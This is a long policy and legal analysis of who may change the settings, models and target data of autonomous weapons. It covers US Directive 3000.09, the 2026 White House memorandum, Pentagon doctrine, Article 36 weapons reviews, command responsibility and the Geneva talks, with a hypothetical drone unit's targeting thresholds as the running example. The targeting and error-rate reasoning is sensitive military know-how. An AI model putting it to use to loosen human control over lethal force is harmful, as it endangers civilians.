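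### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This includes weapons that an operator watches and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may find and track objects by itself, suggest them to the operator and guide itself on the final approach to the target, so a Ukrainian drone with terminal guidance would normally be semi-autonomous.

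A specific group is a particular set of targets, such as one formation of tanks, and not a type of vehicle. If the captain's operator marks four tankers parked beside a barn and the drones attack those four, they are semi-autonomous. If she orders them to attack any fuel tanker in the valley, they are autonomous, even if those four are the only tankers there. By the same test, a drone with terminal guidance becomes autonomous if its software is allowed to switch to a similar vehicle after losing the first.

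The directive does not apply to unarmed drones, mines, cyber tools or systems that are not weapons, so it probably would not cover software like Lavender, which recommends targets to officers. CSIS argues that the whole chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions instead. Under CSIS's broader definition, lowering a threshold in an intelligence office could require the same checks as lowering one on a drone. That would close a gap in the rules, but reviewers would have to decide which software is part of the weapon, and the software in an operations room changes constantly.

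### Human judgment and the loop

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not contain the words "in the loop," though many people, including some senior officials, believe it means that a person must always be in the loop. Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the omission was intentional.

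According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), human judgment means broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. A person can assess the situation and deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons.

Horowitz gives the example of Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has protected Navy ships at close range since 1980. An operator normally controls it but can switch it to automatic when there are too many threats for a person to handle. He also imagines a missile that a pilot launches where jamming has cut communications. The missile uses its own recognition software to look for a target, and nobody can call it back. He thinks this still involves human judgment, because a commander authorised the use of force and a pilot decided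 to launch. He considers an autonomous tank much harder to justify, because it could meet many different situations and targets.

If human judgment comes before launch, much of it consists of choosing the area, the target types and the duration. Whoever sets these values needs to understand their effects at least as well as an operator who approves individual shots.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. The directive requires "appropriate" levels of human judgment, which leaves much to interpretation. A battalion commander cannot tell from the directive whether one operator is enough to watch eight drones, for example. Supporters can reply that no single level of supervision would suit both a ship's gun and a tank.

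### Limits on time and area, and controls

The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

The captain's technician wanted the drones to keep searching after their radio link failed. A drone without a link cannot ask for input, so it would have to stop when it reached the edge of its area or ran out of time. The rule could allow ten more minutes of searching inside the valley, but not following a truck over the ridge.

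Operators must also be able to see which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. The Patriot crews of 2003 needed this information, and a screen that warned "ready will launch" might have saved the F/A-18. The directive also requires clear procedures for switching functions on and off, the feature of Aegis that the CNAS principles of 2021 emphasise. Such procedures are of little use once a weapon is out of contact, so Horowitz's missile is hard to reconcile with another of the department's principles, that people should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

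### Senior review and its exemptions

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice. Before formal development, the Pentagon's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree. Before fielding, the head of acquisition takes the place of the head of research. The directive exempts:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
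- supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, or crewed ships and vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jammers.

The defensive exemptions, which suit systems like Aegis and Patriot, cover attacks on objects, not people. The captain's drones hunt trucks, so they need senior approval if they have a mode that lets them fire without an operator approving each shot. If the officials have approved that mode, she can ask her superiors for permission to use it. Otherwise, nobody in her brigade can permit it.

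An exemption depends on how a unit uses the weapon. The combatant commanders, who run American forces in each region, must ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon outside its exemption without specific approval. Suppose a battalion has a gun that automatically shoots down drones approaching its base. Soldiers would need senior approval to drive the gun forward and use its automatic mode against enemy trucks, even if nobody had changed its software.

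The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in urgent military need. Only four senior officials can request the waiver, and it does not remove the directive's general testing requirements.

### Retesting after a change

After a weapon passes its initial operational tests, any further change must go through appropriate testing, directed by DOT&E, to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. The directive also requires testers to look for new "operating states", which it defines as variables that reflect the system's status.

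For example, the captain's drones might have five states: transit, search, track, attack and return. A state transition matrix shows which states can follow each state, including whether a drone can stay in the same one, so five states give 25 entries. The technician's code would add a sixth state, searching without a link, and increase the matrix to 36 entries. Someone must decide whether a drone can go straight from this new state to an attack, and what happens if the link comes back during the attack. Each new or revised state needs its own tests, and a change to the matrix may require new operational tests of the whole system.

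Retraining the model could change what the drones attack without changing the matrix, because they would still search, track and attack in the same order. The general rule on further changes covers a new model, but the directive does not specify whether the ability to avoid attacking a milk lorry is a critical safety feature. Testers should treat it as one, since a drone without it could pass every test of its states and still be unfit to fly.

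The directive requires testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms on new data. Before the weapon is fielded, officials must also confirm that engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour. The directive does not specify how many hours either change may take, and these requirements do not necessarily mean that a captain may change the weapon.

The armed services must also monitor whether a change in a weapon's surroundings, such as a move from an enemy depot to a village, calls for new tests, even if the weapon itself has not changed. This monitoring may be weak. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials who were building AI weapons and tools for the Pentagon. Three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The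 Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The ten projects came from more than 300, and some were at an early stage, so the survey cannot show how common the problem is across the department. The office that helps teach the responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

### When a change needs a new senior review

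Senior officials must review a modified weapon again if it differs substantially from the version they approved and therefore falls outside that approval. The difference may be in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or the countermeasures expected from the enemy.

The directive does not define "substantially", so whether a change needs new approval depends largely on the wording of the first approval. A battalion can change a good deal without going back to the officials if they approved attacks on "military vehicles in open country", but very little if they approved attacks on two models of truck in one region. A working group of Pentagon staff can advise the services on doubtful cases.

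Suppose the officials have approved the captain's drones for supervised fire at listed military trucks in farmland, and her battalion now makes three requests.

The battalion wants to cut the search area from 40 square kilometres to 10 to keep the drones away from a market. The change is within an approved range, so it needs no new senior review. It also needs no new tests, provided testers have covered areas of that size.

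Shrinking the area can still increase the risk to each object inside it. If the drones fly for as long as before, they will pass over each object four times as often. Suppose a patrol used to pass each milk lorry five times, with a 1% chance of wrongly flagging it on each pass. The chance of at least one wrong flag was about 5% (1 − 0.99⁵). With 20 passes, it is about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰). The drones would see fewer lorries in the smaller area, but each would be at greater risk. The true increase would be smaller if the software tends to judge the same lorry the same way each time. Shortening the patrol in proportion to the area would avoid the problem.

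Adding a new vehicle type, such as the enemy's fuel tanker, changes the target set. If the approval covers military supply vehicles in general, it includes the tanker, and the new entry needs testing but no senior review. The tanker is probably not covered if the approval lists vehicles by model.

The number of entries added to the list does not reliably show whether a change is substantial. Adding three tank models might endanger nobody new, whereas adding one lorry model that the enemy bought from a civilian dealer could endanger every farmer who owns one. The service must also ensure that lawyers review modifications to a weapon. If an operator selects each tanker and the drones have no autonomous mode, the senior review does not apply, but the testing and legal requirements do.

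Retraining the drones' model to recognise trucks under netting affects two items on the directive's list, the algorithms and the enemy's countermeasures. An engineer could argue that the algorithm is the same because only the training pictures are new, or that it has changed because retraining altered millions of numbers in the model. Neither fact shows how much the drones' behaviour will change.

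The approval could settle in advance whether a change to the model is substantial, by limiting the share of civilian lorries that any model may flag in a standard test. Without such a limit, the battalion has to refer the question up the chain of command. If the change is judged substantial, senior officials must approve the model before formal development and again before fielding, which is hard to imagine in 72 hours.

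Specialists could still try the new model on a range in the meantime. Horowitz stresses that the directive does not regulate research, prototyping or experiments, and its definition of fielding excludes testing and exercises. The battalion would need the approvals only before the drones used the model on operations.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, required an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The department may have issued an update without publishing it. If it did, Congress should know, because the secretary must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

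The memorandum orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, which could mean fewer or quicker reviews. But it also requires rigorous testing and calls for AI systems to be reliable and controllable, meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and correct it. A revision could easily satisfy both aims on paper, for example by letting services retrain a model without a new senior review if the retrained model passed a standard test.

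One clause of the memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Pentagon had already fallen out with Anthropic, an AI company that considered the technology too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. The clause would stop a supplier from enforcing such a view by switching a system off, and would stop a manufacturer from sending a retrained model straight to a unit without government approval. The memorandum does not specify who in the government may approve a change, so the wording could include a battalion commander, though the White House probably did not intend that.

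Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American and allied forces. He asked how the department would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. His concern is reasonable, given that Patriot missiles killed two British airmen and an American pilot.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

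The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine two months before the president's order. Bloomberg reviewed the document, which is unclassified but not public, and NDTV carried its report. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." It adds that the speed of war and enemies' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

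This is a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, in the terms used for the captain's drones. The chapter is a forecast, and it does not approve any weapon or remove any review. But officers learn from doctrine what their superiors expect, and a battalion that asks for supervised fire may now find its superiors more receptive.

The document also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If the critical decision is sending out the drones, the first claim is compatible with the directive, but it could mislead readers into thinking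 that a person approves every shot.

A few weeks before the doctrine appeared, the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, which killed an estimated 120 children. Some targeting experts hope that more automation will prevent mistakes. For example, software could compare a proposed target with public maps and alert a person to anything odd. Such a check only adds a reason to stop, so a commander could allow it with much less testing than software that adds targets.

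### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons and software

In September 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum to speed up the approval of weapons against drones, and in November he issued a corrected copy (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). A weapon that has passed a safety review needs another only if it is materially changed. Approvals last for a limited time, and legal reviews have a ten-day limit. Units may get weapons sooner as a result, but the memorandum did not change the rules on operational use.

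"Material change" raises the same difficulty as "substantially differ". A new mounting bracket for a counter-drone gun is presumably not material, but new software for telling drones from birds should be, because it alters what the gun shoots at. The time limit is a good idea for weapons that depend on a recognition model, because someone has to check the model when the approval expires. Even if nobody changes it, a model trained on last year's drones gets worse as the enemy builds new ones.

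The ten-day limit is 240 hours, more than three times the Australian proposal's upper limit of 72. A retrained model that needed its own legal review would therefore miss the Australian deadline if the lawyers took all ten days, unless they had approved the boundaries beforehand.

The Pentagon also has a new instruction on software, in force since 8 September. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that developers must treat AI-written code as unverified and put it through the same or similar checks as handwritten code. A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. The captain's technician could now get his few lines of code from a language model in a minute, but a qualified person would still have to read them. Development teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used.

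### Congress and the Autonomous Warfare Command

Congress may put some of these rules into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes provisions in the Senate committee's annual defence bill for 2027. One section would have the Pentagon assess how using AI affects essential military skills, which is sensible given that Patriot crews lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft. The House committee's shorter version would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive. Their passage was uncertain. Democrats have since won both chambers and will take over the committees on 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), so any provision that fails this year would go to new leaders.

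On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer. The command will build and provide autonomous systems for all the services, and a team called Project Agincourt is preparing it (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The president can create such a command under existing law, but it may need legislation to get its own budget and buying powers (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). The Senate committee's bill would authorise a similar command with its own budget, career fields and authority over operational testing.

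A memo of 30 November set the project's next deadlines, Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The project was to direct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December, consult Congress on the command's powers by 31 December, and nominate a commander by 7 January. The command should begin work by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary laws, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

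The command's approved mission includes the phrase "operationalize adaptation", but the published plans do not specify who could change a threshold or load a retrained model. In a letter of October 2026, the project's leaders promised combatant commanders more freedom to choose systems that suit their region (MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*), but this concerns the choice of equipment, not its settings. The new career fields may matter more for settings, because they could eventually produce the specialists whom West and colleagues found missing in Australia. A command that both promotes and tests autonomous weapons would have an incentive to pass them, so DOT&E or another outside office should keep a say in whether they pass.

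### Freedom for commanders or a minimum decision time

Supporters of wider freedom would let commanders change settings and target data without asking a distant headquarters. Their case is strongest where communications fail, as Horowitz expects them to in a war in the Indo-Pacific. If a brigade keeps control of the threshold and then loses contact with the captain, the threshold is fixed until the link returns. Her judgment may be imperfect, but her drones would otherwise use a threshold that someone chose before the battle, perhaps for a different valley, and she would still have to answer for what they did.

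Isolation is also a reason to limit delegation, because a captain without a link cannot consult the engineers or ask whether her new setting has caused trouble elsewhere. She could safely use a wide range of settings that others tested before the link failed. It is much harder to defend letting her unit retrain a model and use it in combat before anyone outside the unit has seen it.

The opposite proposal is a minimum decision time set by law. For example, the software could block a weapon's release until the target had been on the operator's screen for 60 seconds, unless an authorised official had granted a waiver. A busy headquarters could not then gradually shorten the time without authorisation. In Gaza, according to Abraham's sources, officers under pressure for more targets spent about 20 seconds on each junior one. Under a statutory minimum, that would have required a signed waiver.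 Auditors could also check decision times in the system's records, whereas they would struggle to measure an "appropriate" level of judgment.

Under the minimum, one operator could approve at most 60 attacks an hour, so he would need more than an hour to review the 68 flags from the captain's loose threshold. This would give the captain a reason to keep the threshold strict or find more operators.

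But an operator can look at a screen for 60 seconds without checking anything, and waiting can cause harm. A truck moving at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 830 metres in a minute, enough to leave an empty road and enter a village. When a weapon selects its own targets, no operator decides on each attack, so the law would have to apply to the decision to launch the weapon.

Missile defence would need a standing exception, because the destroyer in the Aegis example had only 90 seconds between detection and impact. Congress could base the exception on the supervised defences that the directive already exempts from senior review. Other waivers are harder to design. Battalion commanders would probably grant most of them on the busiest days, when hurried mistakes are most likely, but few would arrive in time if only the deputy secretary could grant them. Letting brigade commanders grant them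 could be a reasonable compromise, provided that each waiver expired within a day and was reported to Congress.

A delay might work better for changes to settings than for individual shots. A lower threshold could take effect an hour after the captain entered it, or sooner if her superior confirmed it. Most units would lose little because they change settings between flights. The people who tested the drones would have an hour to object.

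## International law on who may change a weapon and its settings

Directive 3000.09 binds only American forces, whereas the law of armed conflict applies to every army at war. States wrote most of that law with guns, bombs and shells in mind, and it has no rule about who may change a weapon's settings. Many of its main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. More than 170 states have joined it, including Australia, Britain, Russia and Ukraine, but not the United States, Israel, India or Türkiye. The protocol requires states to review new weapons, requires people who plan attacks to take precautions, and makes commanders answerable for some of their subordinates' crimes. Other law applies when a state at peace shoots down a drone over its own territory.

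### When a change needs a new weapons review

When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires it to determine whether using the weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The article does not mention modified weapons, so lawyers have to work out how much a weapon must change before it counts as new. No international body checks these reviews, and states may keep them secret.

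The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, takes the widest view of which changes require a legal review. Its 2006 guide to weapons reviews covers existing weapons whose function a state has altered and any weapon modified after passing a review. Read literally, this would include a patch that corrects the clock on a captain's tablet, and no army could review every change that small.

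Damian Copeland, an Australian military lawyer, suggests a narrower approach in *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Reviewers would concentrate on the functions that the law of war regulates, such as identifying a target, and review them again during the weapon's life. The reviewer of a rifle can leave the choice of target to the soldier who fires it, but software makes part of that choice in the captain's drones, so their reviewer has to ask how often the software is wrong. Under this approach, new software for recognising trucks would need a legal review, but a new battery would not.

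GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft on lethal autonomous weapons by government experts in Geneva, proposes a similar test. It recommends a review of any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or on its expected effects. No international court appears to have ruled on modified software, but these tests suggest the following answers for the five classes of change.

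| Class of change | Need for a new review |
|---|---|
| Choosing an approved mode | None, if the reviewers examined that mode |
| Adjusting a value within an approved range | None, if the reviewers examined the whole range |
| Replacing data or a target library | Depends on what else resembles the new entry |
| Changing control logic | Likely, if the code affects what the weapon attacks or when |
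| Retraining or replacing a model | Likely, unless the first review set a test that later models must pass |

The threshold is the hardest setting to classify. The captain's lower threshold raises the number of wrongly flagged objects from about 10 to 49, which is surely a significant effect, but an engineer could say that she has not modified the drones because their software is the same. Reviewers can avoid this argument by examining the worst combination that the approved ranges allow, which is the lowest threshold with supervised fire. If they examine only the manufacturer's recommended settings, their approval does little to establish what the captain may lawfully do with the others.

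A weapon may also need a new review even if nobody has modified it. According to the ICRC's commentary on the protocol, reviewers judge a weapon by the normal use they expect at the time of the review. If they expected the drones to hunt trucks in farmland, their review did not cover using them in a town. Article 36 also covers new methods of warfare, so a plan to use the drones in a town could itself require a review.

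Software that keeps learning during a campaign is harder to review. Netta Goussac, then a legal adviser at the ICRC, explained in *Safety net or tangled web* (2019) that a legal review depends on being able to predict how a weapon will behave. Similarly, Homeland Security Newswire notes that certification establishes that a system met certain requirements at one point in time. An enemy can also feed misleading examples to a weapon that learns from its sensor data. A lawyer might reasonably approve a retrained model that engineers have frozen and tested, but refuse one that keeps changing after take-off.

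Legal reviews could start long before a captain asks for a change. The UN's disarmament office describes procurement as the phase in which states specify how people will interact with a system and conduct legal reviews (UNODA, 2026). At that stage, an army could still require the manufacturer to supply error rates for every permitted threshold. It would have much less leverage once the drones were deployed.

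States disagree about how far the duty extends. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, stresses that Article 36 reviews are already a legal obligation. Türkiye, which has not joined the protocol, stated for the record in Geneva that each state conducts reviews according to its own obligations, and that agreeing to the experts' text did not make the rules customary law. The ICRC considers that every state should review its weapons, because without reviews it cannot be sure of using only lawful ones. This argument is persuasive as practical advice, and the United States has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s without joining the protocol. It gives weaker support to the claim that a state outside the protocol breaks the law each time it loads an unreviewed model.

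### Who must take precautions

Article 57 places the duties of precaution and proportionality mainly on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who must do everything feasible to verify the target. Several states have declared that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances.

During the negotiations in the 1970s, Switzerland complained that this wording could burden junior soldiers with responsibilities that belonged to higher ranks. Austria agreed, and doubted that junior personnel could judge proportionality during an attack. When Switzerland ratified the protocol in 1982, it declared that these duties applied only to commanders at the level of a battalion or group and above. Under that declaration, the duties would have fallen on a Swiss captain's battalion commander rather than on the captain.

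Switzerland withdrew this reservation in 2005. When Austria ratified, also in 1982, it declared that a commander's decision should be judged on the information actually available at the time, and did not mention rank. According to the ICRC's commentary, most delegations wanted one rule for all situations, including close combat, where officers of low rank may have to make grave decisions about civilians. This history therefore gives little support to a legal rule that only a colonel may set a threshold.

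Still, the Swiss had a point that applies better to thresholds than to close combat, because the captain depends on error rates that engineers measured elsewhere. It is feasible for her to ask for those rates, but she can't measure them herself. Article 87 requires commanders to make their subordinates aware of their legal obligations, in keeping with their level of responsibility. By the same reasoning, an officer who lets a captain change the threshold should also give her the error rates.

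Suppose the captain lowers the threshold at 6 pm and chooses the search area. Her operator launches the drones at 8 pm, and at 2 am one of them fires on a lorry. On a narrow reading of Article 57, the captain and the operator decided on the attack by launching the drones, and setting the threshold only prepared the weapon, like an armourer adjusting a rifle's sights. On a broader reading, setting the threshold was part of planning the attack, because it helped determine which objects the drones would hit.

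The broader reading is more convincing in the captain's case. With supervised fire, the drone may select the lorry before any person has looked at it, so most of the verification has to happen in the choice of settings. She also knew about a particular mission when she changed the number. An armourer's adjustment, by contrast, makes a rifle hit what the soldier aims at but doesn't affect who the soldier thinks is an enemy.

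It is less convincing to call an engineer a planner of every later attack if he approved a range of 0.7 to 0.9 two years earlier with no particular attack in mind. His role still matters legally, because his work informed the weapons review and Article 57 also requires constant care for civilians in military operations generally. A staff officer who sends a new threshold to a hundred drones for tonight's raid is much more like the captain, even if he is 500 kilometres away. The useful questions are whether someone had a particular operation in mind and whether their choice affected its targets.

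The same article requires an attack to stop if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. Britain declared in 1998 that this duty extends to those with the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. The operator on the loop has both while his link works. If the link fails, nobody can stop the attack, so precautions have to be taken beforehand by limiting where the drone may go and for how long.

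A time limit can greatly reduce the risk that civilians arrive after a commander has checked for them. If there is a 5% chance each hour that refugees enter the valley, the chance that they arrive is about 10% during a two-hour patrol and about 40% during a ten-hour one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If the captain verified at six in the evening that the road was empty of civilians, her check would be much less reliable by four in the morning.

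### Who answers for unlawful harm

Command responsibility makes a commander criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a military commander is liable only if she had effective control over the people who committed the crimes, knew or in the circumstances should have known about the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power. Those measures can include stopping the crimes or reporting them to the authorities.

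The court for the former Yugoslavia defined effective control as the material ability to prevent or punish the conduct. It also required a commander to have had some information that put him on notice. The "should have known" standard is stricter, because a commander who avoided finding out is less likely to escape liability.

A drone cannot be the subordinate in this rule because it cannot commit a crime, so the prosecutor needs a person who did. There may be no such person if the captain's drone kills a milk lorry driver because its new model misclassified him as a soldier. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, although the Yugoslav court accepted recklessness, but not negligence, in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo. A technician who retrained a model carelessly would probably not have committed this crime, in which case his commander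 could not be liable for failing to prevent it.

The legal position changes if people keep using the model after they learn what it does. Suppose the records show on Tuesday that the drones are attacking milk lorries, and on Wednesday the operator launches them over the same road without changing anything. A prosecutor could argue that he was at least reckless. If the captain saw the records and let him continue, there is a serious question whether she is also liable, either as a direct participant or as his commander.

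It becomes harder to establish responsibility when different people write, approve and use the change.

| Person | Probably knows | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who wrote the change | How it works | The model, but not where the drones fly |
| Officer who approved it | The test results | Whether units may load it |
| Captain who used it | The valley and the mission | When and where the drones fly |

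The captain does not command the engineer, who may be a civilian in another country. The engineer's employer controls his work but may never see a record of a strike. The approving officer may have known that the model performed badly in towns without knowing that anyone would fly it over one. Each could have prevented the death, but perhaps none had both the knowledge and the control that a conviction requires. *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) describes an "accountability gap" in which legal and moral responsibility do not coincide.

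A commander's distance from his troops can also weaken the case against him. In 2018 the appeals judges of the International Criminal Court acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose troops had committed crimes in the Central African Republic, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered the difficulties he faced as a remote commander. The decision was controversial and split the judges three to two. A headquarters that changes drone settings remotely might try a similar defence, but its ability to do so would be good evidence that it could have sent safer settings.

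An army can discipline a captain for leaving the approved range, or an officer for approving a model without reading the tests, even if neither committed a war crime. Under Article 91 of the protocol, the state is also responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations. The driver's family would not need to prove which of three people was at fault, but they would still need to show that the attack broke the law. An honest mistake made after taking every feasible precaution may not be a violation.

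Good records help under each of these rules because they show who changed the threshold, when, and what that person could have known. But reading them can give a commander the knowledge that makes her liable, so she has a reason not to look. An army could keep her from claiming ignorance by requiring her to sign a short weekly summary of every strike and setting.

### The draft rules from Geneva

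The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or have indiscriminate effects. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Its group of experts on autonomous weapons met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to work on "elements of an instrument", a set of provisions that could later become a treaty, a political declaration or something else.

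The experts' draft of December 2025 would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways for states to ensure it:

- restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- ensure that the weapon cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning in real time;
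- ensure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it destroys or disables itself;
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

The second measure comes closest to deciding who may change a setting. The wording was stronger by September 2026, judging by Human Rights Watch's statement to the talks, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which describes a paragraph meant to ensure that only a human can change the target and mission parameters. This would stop a drone that found few trucks from lowering its own threshold. But the captain, her technician and the manufacturer's engineer could all still make the change, because they are all human. A tired operator could also make it by tapping "accept" whenever the software proposed a new value.

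Türkiye's interpretation is more permissive still. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the last day's session, its delegate said that the paragraph does not rule out autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human has previously authorised. If the captain authorised thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9, a drone might then change its own threshold within that range. This looks like delegation within an approved range, except that the drone selects the setting instead of a person. Armies that accept this would need to know how the drone selects it, because it could lower the threshold to 0.7 whenever targets were scarce.

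The text was cut considerably in its final week. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that the chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, circulated a revision on 3 September and explained it to the delegates. He removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transfers because some states objected to "shall" and a softer word might have weakened existing obligations. He also replaced terms such as "substantially" with "material", which he considered clearer, though it raises the same difficulty as in the American memorandum on counter-drone weapons.

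Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for further cuts to the text. The adopted version affirms the need for human control and judgment but no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Traceability matters for settings because a state that cannot trace a threshold to the person who set it will struggle to hold anyone responsible. Removing the reference to design and development also draws attention away from the engineers who decide which settings a captain will have.

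### The definition agreed in September 2026

The experts adopted their report, officially dated 4 September, by consensus. It contains a working definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The December draft had described such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon would still have fit this description if someone had set its target parameters beforehand.

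Hours before the adoption, In den Bosch recorded the group's understanding that the new definition depends on what a system can do. The experts had considered and rejected definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function. On that understanding, the captain's drones would probably count as autonomous if they have a mode that lets them fire without approval, even on nights when an operator approves every shot. Choosing the safer mode would change how she must supervise them but not their classification. An update that let a simpler drone fire without approval would bring it within the definition.

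He also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets", which closely matches the American exception. The people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack must have picked out the group themselves, as the captain's operator would by marking the four tankers beside the barn. Sari (2026) notes that the American directive defines an operator as a person, so a person must make any assessment it reserves to the operator.

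The definition creates no new obligations and is open to revision. But states had disagreed for over a decade about which weapons they were discussing, and a shared description makes it harder for a government to accept a rule on autonomous weapons and then say it has no such weapons.

### The review conference of November 2026

The experts asked the convention's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, to endorse their elements and decide on future work. By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules. They included 70 of the convention's members, a majority, but the convention decides by consensus, so they could not outvote a member that objected.

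Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). Earlier in the week, Russia's procedural objections had forced several formal meetings to be cancelled (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026).

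Delegates reached a compromise on 21 November. A group of experts will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, called this a "concrete result", while Human Rights Watch called it "pushing the can down the road". Both descriptions are fair, because the new mandate goes further than the previous one, which only asked for elements of an instrument, but still promises no treaty.

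### The argument over a treaty

Russia opposes new rules because it holds that international humanitarian law already applies fully to these weapons. Its delegate saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and wanted each state to decide how to exercise human control, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules and sought flexibility on human judgment, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Türkiye opposes a binding instrument and does not accept that human control must mean constant direct control.

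This position is stronger than campaigners sometimes allow. Existing law forbids an attack on the milk lorries, whoever set the threshold and whatever software the drone uses. A national directive can be much more detailed than anything 128 governments will agree on. A treaty that fixed permitted settings would soon be out of date, and a treaty that the main military powers did not join would not bind many of the armies that use these weapons.

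Austria replied that different national approaches and interpretations could undermine the application of the law. For example, one ally may treat the modified model as a new weapon, while another may treat the change as routine maintenance. Austria also argued that more discussion that did not aim at a treaty would not settle the remaining disputes. A treaty could at least set a common test for when a modification needs review, and common limits on time, area and types of target.

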